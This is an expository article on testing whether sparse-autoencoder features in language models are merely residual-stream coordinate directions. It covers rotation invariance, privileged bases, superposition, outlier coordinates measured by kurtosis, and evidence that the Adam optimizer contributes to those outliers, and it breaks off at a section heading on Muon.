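# Testing whether learned features in language models are merely residual-stream basis directions

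## The residual stream, its coordinates and learned features

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes with them. To explain how models arrive at their outputs, interpretability researchers often train a much smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on these lists. The SAE rebuilds each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features, and many match something a person can name, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge.

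An SAE returns thousands of features, sometimes millions. A researcher needs to check that these are not just the individual entries of each list of numbers, which were there before the SAE was trained. If they are, training the SAE was wasted effort, because anyone could have read the entries directly. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) raised the same worry about the model's neurons in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where they trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They also checked the entries, and report in one sentence that they found no strong correlation with the features.

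### A running sum

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, starts by splitting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers. $d$ is 512 in the small open model Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, and it can reach the tens of thousands in large models. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on one token's vector at a time.

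Neither block replaces the vector. Each one computes an update and adds it on. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write layer $l$ as two additions, which in slightly simplified notation are

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l, \qquad x^{l} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x^{\text{mid}}).$$

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

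The residual stream is the running total of the embedding and everything the blocks have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying its vector by a matrix, and writes to it by adding the output of another matrix. A coordinate is one entry of the residual stream, such as the 17th number on every token, or the direction corresponding to that entry.

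### Three different things called neurons

Inside an MLP block there are two more sets of numbers, and it is easy to confuse them with coordinates. The block first multiplies the residual stream by a matrix that widens it, typically from $d$ entries to $4d$. It applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each of the $4d$ numbers separately. A second matrix then brings the result back down to $d$ entries, and the block adds these to the residual stream:

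$$h = g(x\,W_{\text{in}}), \qquad m = h\,W_{\text{out}}.$$

The entries of $h$ are the hidden units of the MLP. They are neurons in the strict sense used by Ferrando and colleagues, who keep the word for values that come out of an element-wise nonlinearity and call everything else a "unit" or "dimension". The entries of $m$ are MLP output coordinates. The block adds entry 17 of $m$ to entry 17 of the residual stream, so the two vectors share a basis, and an MLP output coordinate is one block's contribution to a residual-stream coordinate.

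Many authors use "neuron" more loosely than this. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) defines "neuron" in a footnote as any basis-aligned direction, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. Its SAEs work on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, so the "neurons" it compares with features are all entries of $d$-dimensional vectors, not hidden units. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses "neuron basis" for the coordinates of the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines all these vectors separately and refers to the neuron basis of each.

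Arora and colleagues looked for small sets of units in Llama 3.1 8B that were enough for the model to choose between singular and plural verbs, with every other unit held at its average value. The sets of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than the sets of MLP output coordinates. A reader who confuses these two kinds of "neuron" could misjudge the number of units needed by that factor.

They guess that the nonlinearity is the reason. Because $g$ acts on each hidden unit separately, the axes of $h$ are special, and researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. The architecture does not single out the residual stream's coordinates in this way, since one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices around it to match without changing the model's outputs. However, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) discusses coordinates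 in trained models whose values are up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. The architecture alone is therefore not enough reason to dismiss the coordinates.

### Directions, projections and cosine similarity

A three-dimensional example shows the geometry needed to compare features with coordinates. Suppose a token's embedding is $(1, 0, 2)$, an attention block adds $(0, 2, -1)$ and an MLP block adds $(2, 0, 1)$. The residual stream is then their sum, $x = (3, 2, 2)$.

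A direction in this space is conventionally written as a unit vector, meaning a vector of length 1, because length does not affect where a vector points. The coordinate directions are $e_1 = (1,0,0)$, $e_2 = (0,1,0)$ and $e_3 = (0,0,1)$. The vector $u = (\tfrac23, \tfrac23, \tfrac13)$ is also a unit vector, because its squared entries add up to 1.

The projection of $x$ onto $u$ measures how far $x$ extends along $u$. It is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, $3\cdot\tfrac23 + 2\cdot\tfrac23 + 2\cdot\tfrac13 = 4$. Projecting $x$ onto $e_1$ gives its first entry, 3, so reading a coordinate is a special case of projecting onto a direction. The projection of the running sum is the sum of its terms' projections. Of the total of 4, $\tfrac43$ comes from the embedding, 1 from the attention block and $\tfrac53$ from the MLP block.

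The cosine similarity of two directions is the projection of one unit vector onto the other. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine similarity of $u$ with $e_1$ is $\tfrac23$, which is again the first entry of $u$. Once a feature's vector is scaled to length 1, its entries are its cosine similarities with all the coordinate directions, so one kind of test takes very little computation. A feature with the vector $(0.99, 0.1, 0.1)$ is aligned, because it puts nearly all its weight on one coordinate, while $u$ is distributed.

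### What a sparse autoencoder learns

An SAE has two halves. In the version that Templeton and colleagues trained, the encoder computes a number for each feature $i$,

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(w_i^{\text{enc}} \cdot x + b_i^{\text{enc}}\right),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i^{\text{dec}}.$$

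Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert w_i^{\text{dec}} \rVert.$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that every active feature increases. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector because otherwise the SAE could shrink every $f_i$ and lengthen every decoder vector to compensate, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. A feature's activation on a token is the product $f_i(x)\,\lVert w_i^{\text{dec}} \rVert$, which is how much of the feature's direction the SAE adds to reconstruct that token's vector.

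Each feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which the SAE adds to its reconstruction, and the two can differ. Templeton and colleagues take the decoder vector, scaled to length 1, as the feature's direction. Cunningham and colleagues force the two directions to be equal, partly to avoid ambiguity about which one represents the feature.

The reconstruction is approximate. In the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. Marks and colleagues report that their SAEs for the much smaller Pythia-70M left between 1% and 15% of the variance unexplained.

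These equations allow an SAE to learn the coordinates. A dictionary with two features per coordinate, one pointing each way because ReLU never gives a negative activation, can rebuild every vector exactly. For $x = (3, 2, 2)$ it needs three active features and has a penalty of $7\lambda$. If the dictionary also contains $u$, using $u$ alone with an activation of 4 gives $(\tfrac83, \tfrac83, \tfrac43)$, which misses $x$ by a squared error of exactly 1, for a loss of $1 + 4\lambda$. This is lower than $7\lambda$ whenever $\lambda$ is above $\tfrac13$. For a token with the vector $(3, 0, 0)$, however, the plain coordinate would be the better choice. Which directions end up in the dictionary therefore depends on where the model's vectors lie, and an SAE that returned coordinates would still be working correctly.

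### Polysemanticity and superposition

Researchers looked for units other than single neurons or coordinates because these can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

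One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. An active feature then slightly resembles several others, but the model can tolerate this interference as long as few features are active at once.

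The residual stream seems a natural place for superposition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the MLP blocks below have 100 times as many hidden units as the stream has coordinates, and so do the blocks above. All communication between them passes through the stream's $d$ coordinates. If superposition occurs there, most features cannot have a coordinate to themselves.

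### Three strengths of the hypothesis

"The features are merely coordinates" can mean several things, and evidence against one version may leave another untouched. From the boldest claim to the most modest:

1. Every feature is a coordinate.
2. Some features are coordinates.
3. Features are distinct from coordinates but no better as units of analysis.

Counting makes it hard to believe that every feature is a coordinate. The dictionaries of Marks and colleagues have 32,768 features for the 512 coordinates of Pythia-70M, or 64 per coordinate. Even counting the positive and negative directions of each axis separately gives only 1,024 directions, so the claim could hold only if the dictionary consisted mostly of near-copies, or of dead features that never activate. Dead features made up about 65% of the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Counting cannot rule out these possibilities, but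 testing a modest random sample of live features can. One test correlates a feature's activation with the value of each coordinate, token by token. Another examines the entries of the feature's decoder vector. A single feature that clearly matches no coordinate refutes the claim as worded, and a sample shows whether that feature is typical.

It is much harder to rule out that some features are coordinates. If 10 of 32,768 features were aligned with coordinates, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 97% of the time. Correlation and geometry are still the right tools, but researchers have to apply them to the whole dictionary and examine the extreme cases, which an average would hide. Bricken and colleagues, who compared features with neurons, grant that some features might line up with a neuron and set out only to show that others do not.

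A few matches between learned features and coordinates would not be very surprising either. When Cunningham and colleagues searched a dictionary for the feature that responded most to an apostrophe, the top result was one they label an "outlier dimension feature". Unusual training can also make coordinates meaningful. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models with most weights fixed at zero, in which neurons and "residual channels" often correspond to natural concepts.

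Showing that learned features are better than coordinates requires comparing their usefulness. One test is whether a person, or a language model in the person's place, can describe what a feature responds to more accurately than what a coordinate responds to. Another is whether changing a feature alters the model's output more specifically than changing a coordinate does. Correlation and geometry cannot show that features are better, because even a random direction in a high-dimensional space, which takes no training to obtain, has a low cosine similarity with every coordinate.

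Features do not always outperform neurons in such comparisons. Using an improved method for choosing units, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 hidden units were enough to reproduce Llama's verb agreement almost perfectly, matching SAE features without requiring an SAE. This is serious evidence against the view that features must outperform neurons. It is much weaker evidence in favor of residual-stream coordinates, because hidden units, unlike coordinates, have a nonlinearity of their own.

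## Why features need not line up with coordinates

It seems natural to ask what the 17th number in the residual stream means. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it means anything in particular, which is that one could rotate the stream without changing what the model does. The argument has four steps:

1. Every layer reads from the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding the output of another matrix.
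2. Rotating the stream, and changing every one of those matrices to compensate, leaves the model's outputs exactly as they were.
3. So nothing in the function that the model computes singles out the coordinates.
4. So the architecture gives no reason to expect features to lie on coordinates.

### Rotating a model

Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates and holds $x = (3, 1)$ on some token. A layer reads it with the weights $w = (1, 2)$ and gets $3\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 2 = 5$. Rotating both vectors counterclockwise by 45 degrees changes the stream to $(1.41, 2.83)$ and the weights to $(-0.71, 2.12)$, but the layer still gets $-1 + 6 = 5$. The result is the same because it depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, which the rotation doesn't change.

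Writing to the stream works the same way. If a block in the original model adds $(0, 1)$, the corresponding block in the rotated model must add $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The stream is then $(3, 2)$ in the original model and $(0.71, 3.54)$ in the rotated one, which is $(3, 2)$ turned by 45 degrees. A later layer that reads with $w$ in the original model, and with the rotated $w$ in the rotated model, computes 7 in both.

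With $d$ coordinates, a matrix $R$ does the rotating, and its transpose $R^\top$ undoes it. For an MLP block, the new quantities are

$$x' = xR, \qquad W_{\text{in}}' = R^\top W_{\text{in}}, \qquad W_{\text{out}}' = W_{\text{out}}R.$$

The hidden units receive $x'W_{\text{in}}' = xRR^\top W_{\text{in}} = xW_{\text{in}}$, as before, so they take the same values $h$. The block then writes $hW_{\text{out}}R$, which is its old output rotated. In attention blocks, the matrices that read from the stream change in the same way as $W_{\text{in}}$, and the one that writes to it changes in the same way as $W_{\text{out}}$. If we also rotate the embeddings and apply the inverse rotation to the final matrix, every possible next token gets the same score as in the original model.

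Specifying a rotation of a 512-dimensional space takes 130,816 independent angles, and each choice of angles gives Pythia-70M different coordinates but the same behavior. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues point out that $R$ can be any invertible matrix, not just a rotation, as long as we multiply its inverse into the matrices that read from the residual stream.

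They also derive that if a model's basis is arbitrary, a feature should be spread across the coordinates, with about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length on each. For Pythia-70M that is about 0.044, compared with 1 for a feature that lies exactly on a coordinate.

### Why neurons are different

The same trick fails for the hidden units of an MLP, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Applying ReLU to $(1, -1)$ gives $(1, 0)$, which has length 1. Rotating $(1, -1)$ by 45 degrees first gives $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, with length 1.41. No later rotation can make the two results equal, since rotations preserve length. One can still reorder the hidden units, or rescale each by a positive number, and compensate elsewhere in the network, but these changes are far more limited and don't mix units.

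ReLU also makes it useful for a feature to have its own hidden unit. A negative bias on that unit can filter out weak, noisy activations of the feature without affecting other features. If the feature shares its units with other features, the same bias also reduces the activations of those features.

Elhage and colleagues (2021) call a basis privileged when some aspect of the architecture encourages features to align with its directions. By their count, only three kinds of vector in a transformer have a privileged basis: tokens, attention patterns (which record how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the hidden units of the MLPs. The residual stream does not have one, and neither do the queries, keys and values that attention blocks compute from it.

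The result depends on an unusual property of transformers. ResNets, a family of image models that also keep a running sum, apply nonlinear functions to that sum, either directly or whenever a layer reads it, so having residual connections is not enough for the rotation argument to apply to them.

However, a privileged basis does not guarantee that features align with coordinates. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis only a minimal condition for asking whether individual units are interpretable. MLP neurons meet this condition but have still been hard to interpret. The 2021 paper reports little success with them, except for neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

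### Normalization

The first premise is not quite true, because in most transformers a normalization step comes between the residual stream and each matrix that reads from it. The classic version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the coordinates from each coordinate and divides the result by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain and adds a learned bias.

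Rotation does not affect the division, because the division scales the whole vector by one number, which depends on the vector's length after the subtraction, and rotation preserves that length.

LayerNorm's mean subtraction is harder to handle. It turns $(3, 2, 2)$, whose average is $\tfrac73$, into $(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13)$, which removes the vector's component along $(1, 1, 1)$. Rotating the stream would move that component to another direction, and LayerNorm would then remove the wrong one. But no layer reads the removed component, so one can remove it in advance from the embeddings and from everything the blocks write. The subtraction then has no effect, and one can drop it before rotating. The direction $(1, 1, 1)$ also weights every coordinate equally, so removing it favors none of them.

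LayerNorm's gains stretch each coordinate by a different amount, but the matrix multiplication that follows can do the same stretching. With gains $(2, 1)$ and weights $(1, 2)$, a layer that receives the normalized vector $(a, b)$ computes $2a + 2b$. Without gains, the weights $(2, 2)$ give the same answer. The 2021 paper uses this kind of rewriting to fold everything in LayerNorm except the division into the neighboring weights.

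The rewriting shows that the model's function has no preferred coordinates, but it does not show that training treats the coordinates alike. During training the gains are separate numbers, one per coordinate, and each can drift in its own way. The *Privileged Bases* paper calls LayerNorm the one notable operation in a standard transformer's forward pass that depends on the basis. Its replacement uses a single gain $\alpha$ and no subtraction:

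$$x_i \mapsto \alpha\,\frac{x_i}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac1d \textstyle\sum_j x_j^2}.$$

This operation works the same way in any set of perpendicular axes. Elhage and colleagues trained models with it that performed as well as models with ordinary LayerNorm, and rotating one of these models after training barely changed its loss. A transformer can therefore satisfy the premises almost perfectly and still predict text just as well.

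### Hewitt's objection

The 2021 paper describes the residual stream as having a deeply linear structure. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt objects to the word "linear" and asks what the stream is supposed to be linear with respect to.

The residual stream at a late layer is the sum of what the earlier blocks have added, but this does not make it linear in a useful sense. If a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the stream halfway up the model, the final layer does not become its old value plus $v$, or plus some simple function of $v$, because every block above the change gets a different input and responds to it nonlinearly. Hewitt also notes that a network with no residual connections is "linear" in the same weak sense, since its latest layer is a weighted sum of all the layers so far, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest.

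Hewitt does not accept that layers perform a "linear read" either. An MLP block begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, but this linear first step does not make the whole block any more linear.

Hewitt is right about all of this, and nearly all of it is compatible with the rotation argument. The argument requires each block to read from and write to the stream through a matrix. Between those points, the block can be arbitrarily nonlinear, because it receives exactly the same numbers in the rotated model. Hewitt's point instead undermines the inference that methods that add vectors to the stream are reliable because the stream is additive. Hewitt grants that such methods often work to some extent, but wants researchers to judge them by their results rather than by the architecture.

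Some models, however, have a normalization step after the second matrix of the MLP block, which is how Hewitt writes the block. The gains in this step act on the coordinates just before the block adds its update to the stream. The second matrix cannot absorb them, because the normalization divides by the length the vector had before the gains scaled it. Rotating such a model would require replacing its $d$ gains with a full $d \times d$ matrix, which the original architecture does not have, so the architecture slightly privileges the model's coordinates.

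### More features than coordinates

Superposition provides a second argument, which does not involve rotation. Suppose a model with 512 coordinates represents 2,048 features, all pointing in clearly different directions. At most 1,024 of them can align with a coordinate axis, counting both directions of each axis, so at least 1,024 must involve more than one coordinate.

Opposite directions belong in the count because small networks use them. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues compress a list of $n$ feature values $x$ into $m$ numbers, $h = Wx$, and then estimate the original list as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. With 20 features of unequal importance, 5 dimensions and every feature always present, the network represented the five most important features at right angles and did not represent the others. As features were made rarer, the network represented more of them, at first in pairs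 with exactly opposite directions and later in more complicated arrangements. A version with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

The rotation argument applies to this toy network too. No nonlinearity acts on $h$, and the output depends on $W$ only through the product $W^\top W$, which stays the same if all the features are rotated together. Even in the network with five features in five dimensions, where each feature could have had its own coordinate, aligning them that way would have given the same loss as any rotation of that arrangement.

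The counting argument depends on the premise that the model has 2,048 features. Training an SAE with 2,048 dictionary entries does not establish this, because the researcher chooses the dictionary's size.

Even if the premise holds, we can infer little from the count about the remaining features. Each could spread over all 512 coordinates or over just two. There are 130,816 ways to pick two coordinates out of 512 and four ways to choose their signs, which gives 523,264 directions that weight two coordinates equally. If all 2,048 features were among these directions, none would count as aligned, but each would be closely tied to two coordinates that anyone could read directly. The count also doesn't determine how many features are aligned, which could be any number from 0 to 1,024.

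The counting argument applies to neurons as well as coordinates, since a nonlinearity does not create extra units. It also does not depend on how training treats the basis. The toy-models paper separates the two issues by listing four increasingly strict properties a representation might have: it breaks down into features, the features are directions, they are not in superposition, and they align with the basis. Elhage and colleagues expect the first two to be widespread and the other two to hold only sometimes.

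### An older form of the argument

Long before transformers existed, researchers discussed whether single units carry meanings. Arora and colleagues credit Paul Smolensky with the observation that a network's high-level concepts need not align with individual neurons. Smolensky's chapter "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models" appeared in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), a collection on the neural networks of the time. The two interpretations in its title describe the same network at two levels.

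A network can be described at a lower level, by the activity of each unit, or at a higher level, by patterns of activity across many units. Smolensky held that the concepts people consciously use correspond to these patterns. A single unit plays a small part in many patterns, and what it represents is finer-grained than any such concept. Smolensky thought descriptions of patterns would often be approximate or incomplete, so he did not consider the higher level simply better.

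A unit is a coordinate, and a pattern of activity across units is a direction. If a network consisted only of linear maps, switching between units and patterns would just be a change of basis, and the equations would look much the same. The residual stream is closer to linear than neurons are, so the case for describing it by directions is stronger.

Smolensky observed in *Proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) that training never specifies what values the hidden units should take, because they represent neither inputs nor outputs. The same is true of the coordinates in the middle of a transformer. Nobody assigns them meanings, so if some of them have meanings, training must have produced those meanings.

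### "Need not align" and "do not align"

Training could produce features that line up with coordinates without contradicting the rotation argument. Suppose that 512 of Pythia-70M's features were at right angles to one another. Some rotation would then place each of them exactly on a coordinate, and the rotated model would give the same probabilities for every text. The equivalent models would therefore include some with hundreds of aligned features, and no test of the model's outputs could distinguish these from the rest.

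Concluding that features do not align with the coordinates, and not just that they need not, requires assuming that training picks a member of this family without regard to the coordinates. The *Privileged Bases* paper states this assumption and reports that it fails, because trained models have outlier coordinates with values far larger than an arbitrary basis would produce. The 2021 paper's suggestion that it "doesn't really make sense" to examine the residual stream's individual coordinates is therefore too strong.

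Outlier coordinates do not show that learned features align with coordinates. A model could have a few coordinates with very large values while nearly all its features are spread over hundreds of ordinary ones. Testing this requires measuring the features of trained models.

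## Why some coordinates stand out in trained models

Tim Dettmers measured outlier coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. Elhage and colleagues later tried to explain these outliers in the *Privileged Bases* paper. They treated what the outlier coordinates represent, or what purpose they serve, as a separate question from why such large values lie on single coordinates at all.

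Outliers also matter for a practical reason: they make quantization less precise. Engineers often quantize a model, storing its numbers with very few bits, to make it cheaper to run. Four bits allow 16 levels. If these are evenly spaced from −20 to 20, they are 2.7 apart, and 99% of entries drawn from a standard Gaussian round to just two of them. Much of what researchers know about outlier coordinates comes from attempts to avoid this problem.

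Recent models still have outlier coordinates. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found them in all four open models they examined. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, coordinate 1423 is large on most tokens, whatever the text. On the first token, coordinates 1423 and 1806 both exceed 1,000. The paper uses "residual sink" for a coordinate that is large on nearly every token, and "massive activations" for extreme values on a few particular tokens. GPT-OSS has residual sinks but no massive activations.

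Researchers had already noticed similar coordinates in BERT, a language model from 2018. Qiu and colleagues recount that researchers traced them mainly to LayerNorm's gains and biases, and linked them to how the model attends to special tokens, such as the markers between sentences. Clipping the large values severely damaged performance, so the model was evidently using them.

### The kurtosis test

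Showing that a basis is special requires knowing what an ordinary one looks like. A standard way to generate a random direction is to draw $d$ independent numbers from a standard Gaussian and divide the resulting vector by its length. Every direction is equally likely because a multidimensional standard Gaussian has no preferred axes. The vector's length before division is close to $\sqrt d$, so each coordinate of the random direction behaves almost like a Gaussian draw with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. For $d = 1{,}280$, that standard deviation is 0.028, and the largest coordinate is typically about 0.1.

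Now suppose that a token's vector is a sum of many such random directions, each multiplied by some activation. Multiplying Gaussian numbers by a constant leaves them Gaussian, and so does adding independent ones together. The $d$ entries of the token's vector should therefore look like $d$ draws from a single Gaussian. Elhage and colleagues check this with the kurtosis,

$$\text{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\right)^2},$$

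which they compute for many tokens and then average. The fourth power makes rare, large entries count heavily. For a Gaussian the ratio is 3, whatever its scale.

As an example, take 1,279 entries that behave like standard Gaussian draws and add one entry of 20. The fourth powers add up to about $1{,}279 \times 3 + 160{,}000 = 163{,}837$, and the squares to about $1{,}279 + 400 = 1{,}679$. The mean is close enough to zero to ignore, so the kurtosis is

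$$\frac{163{,}837/1{,}280}{(1{,}679/1{,}280)^2} \approx 74.$$

The single large entry accounts for 98% of the numerator of the kurtosis. A random rotation would spread that entry over all the coordinates, contributing about 0.56 to a typical one, and the kurtosis would fall back to about 3.

A kurtosis clearly above 3 implies a privileged basis, because randomly chosen directions would not produce it, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out. The kurtosis would also be 3 if every feature had its own coordinate and its activations followed a Gaussian. Elhage and colleagues consider this unlikely because they expect many features to be sparse.

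Sparse features aligned with coordinates would raise the kurtosis even without outlier coordinates. If each of the 1,280 coordinates were 1 on a random 5% of tokens and 0 on the others, the kurtosis would be about 18. A high kurtosis could therefore come from one outlier coordinate among 1,279 ordinary ones, or from 1,280 coordinates that each carry a feature. Only the second case would support the idea that features are coordinates. Telling the two apart requires checking which coordinates are large and on which tokens.

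### Ruling out normalization and rounding

Elhage and colleagues studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value exceeded 6 on even one token in a batch of about 131,000. A typical layer had only 20 to 60 outlier coordinates, or 2% to 5% of the total. The kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same vectors.

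LayerNorm was an obvious suspect because of its separate gains. With Elhage and colleagues' single-gain replacement, however, the tails were, if anything, heavier. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, went further and removed every learned parameter from the normalization of a 130-million-parameter model. It ended up with the highest kurtosis of all the variants they compared. (They call outlier coordinates "outlier features" and coordinates "neurons", so their outlier features have nothing to do with SAEs.)

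Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested numerical precision as another explanation. Computers store activations with 16 or 32 bits, and a small number can be lost when added to a large one. In one common 16-bit format, $2{,}048 + 0.5$ rounds back to 2,048. A model might therefore do better to keep large and small quantities on separate coordinates.

If so, rotating the trained model should hurt its performance, because rotation mixes the large and small quantities again. But when Elhage and colleagues rotated the model with single-gain normalization, the average increase in loss was much smaller than the variation between random seeds. So although the trained model has outlier coordinates, it does not need its outliers to line up with coordinates. *QuaRot* (2024) applies this by rotating a trained model to remove its outliers without changing its output. It then quantizes the model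 to 4 bits, preserving 99% of its accuracy on tasks where the prompt contains no examples.

Rounding could still matter during training, since gradients also vary greatly in size. To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained two models with fixed random rotations inserted between the residual stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation everywhere, so all its layers worked in one basis while the stream used another. The other used a different rotation for every read and write, so no two layers shared a basis. Both models learned as well as the ordinary model, and the kurtosis of the residual stream was almost exactly 3 in both.

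Elhage and colleagues then measured the rotated vectors at the input to the MLP blocks. In the model with the shared rotation, the tails were about as heavy as in the ordinary model. The outliers now appeared in the basis in which the layers' weights were stored, and no longer in the basis in which the residual stream was summed. This is strong evidence against the precision hypothesis, though they concede that the case is "not completely airtight".

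In the model with separate rotations, the layers' inputs had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers. A single layer seems able to produce only a small effect, and large outliers appear when all the layers share a basis and reinforce one another.

The weights of ordinary models are consistent with this. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) looked for coordinates whose weights in the attention blocks were more than four standard deviations above the matrix average. In LLaMA-2-7B, coordinate 1512 stood out in the matrices that write to the residual stream in all 32 layers, and 54 of the model's 4,096 coordinates stood out in at least three layers for at least one type of attention matrix. Dewage and colleagues suggest that these coordinates are privileged communication channels. Their experiments do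 not test this, because they deleted large weights and components of matrices rather than the coordinates themselves.

### Adam's preference for axes

With normalization and rounding largely excluded, Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, the optimizer that most researchers use to train transformers. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes the weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, $m$ of its gradient and $v$ of the squared gradient, and changes the weight by

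$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The division gives weights with small gradients steps about as large as those of weights with large gradients.

Adam scales each gradient entry separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. Suppose two weights have the gradient $(10, 0.1)$. SGD moves them almost entirely along the first axis. Adam's first step is $(1, 1)$ times the learning rate, up to sign, because it divides each entry by that entry's own size. If we first rotate the gradient by 45 degrees, it becomes $(7.0, 7.1)$. Adam again takes a step of $(1, 1)$, but rotating that step back gives $(1.4, 0)$. SGD takes the same step with or without the rotation.

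This proves that Adam can break the symmetry between coordinates, but not that it creates outliers. Elhage and colleagues had identified Adam by ruling out other explanations, and did not train a model with another optimizer. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran that more direct test in *From Attention to Activation*, using 130-million-parameter versions of GPT-2.

The OrthoAdam optimizer multiplies the gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step in the rotated basis and rotates the step back. This keeps Adam's adaptive steps but no longer ties them to the model's coordinates.

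Most of these runs included two architecture changes: normalization with a single gain, and a modified attention formula called softmax-1. With ordinary softmax, each attention head's weights over the tokens must sum to 1, so when no token is relevant, the head tends to put its weight on the first one. Softmax-1 lets the sum fall below 1. In the table below, lower perplexity means better prediction of text. Both SGD models trained eight times as long as the others.

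| Optimizer | Attention | Normalization | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | softmax-1 | single gain | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | softmax-1 | single gain | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | softmax-1 | single gain | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | softmax-1 | single gain | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | single gain | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | ordinary | single gain | 323.0 | 27.3 |
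| OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | one gain per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | LayerNorm | 188.4 | 26.6 |

The top five rows are good evidence that Adam helps cause the outliers. RMSProp, which also scales each weight's step separately, produces them too, while SGD produces almost none. The same contrast appears in a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. Its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rises above 100 with Adam but stays near 0 throughout training with SGD and momentum, although SGD needs about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

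OrthoAdam's result separates Adam's speed from its preference for coordinate axes. Combined with both architectural changes, OrthoAdam reduced the kurtosis of a 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 352 to 3.0 on tokens after the first, at essentially the same perplexity.

He and colleagues found a similar effect with SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in a rotated basis derived from the gradients instead of a random one. They measured kurtosis differently, averaging each coordinate's size over tokens before comparing coordinates. This measure ranges from 1, when all coordinates are equally large on average, to $d$. Switching from Adam to SOAP reduced it from 61.4 to 5.1 in a 125-million-parameter model.

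The bottom three rows give much less support to the idea that Adam alone causes outliers. OrthoAdam still left large ones whenever Kaul and colleagues restored ordinary attention or separate gains. With separate gains, the kurtosis was higher than the 230.4 they measured for Adam in the same architecture.

Some coordinates may stand out partly because of the first token, where attention sinks and massive activations occur. In longer GPT-2 runs with ordinary attention, OrthoAdam lowered the kurtosis on later tokens from 141.5 to 20.2, but left it at 446 on the first token. In a Llama 2 model of the same size, OrthoAdam without softmax-1 barely changed the kurtosis on any token. Kaul and colleagues contrast their remedy with ones that alter the architecture, but their own best results also required architectural changes.

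### Models trained with Muon

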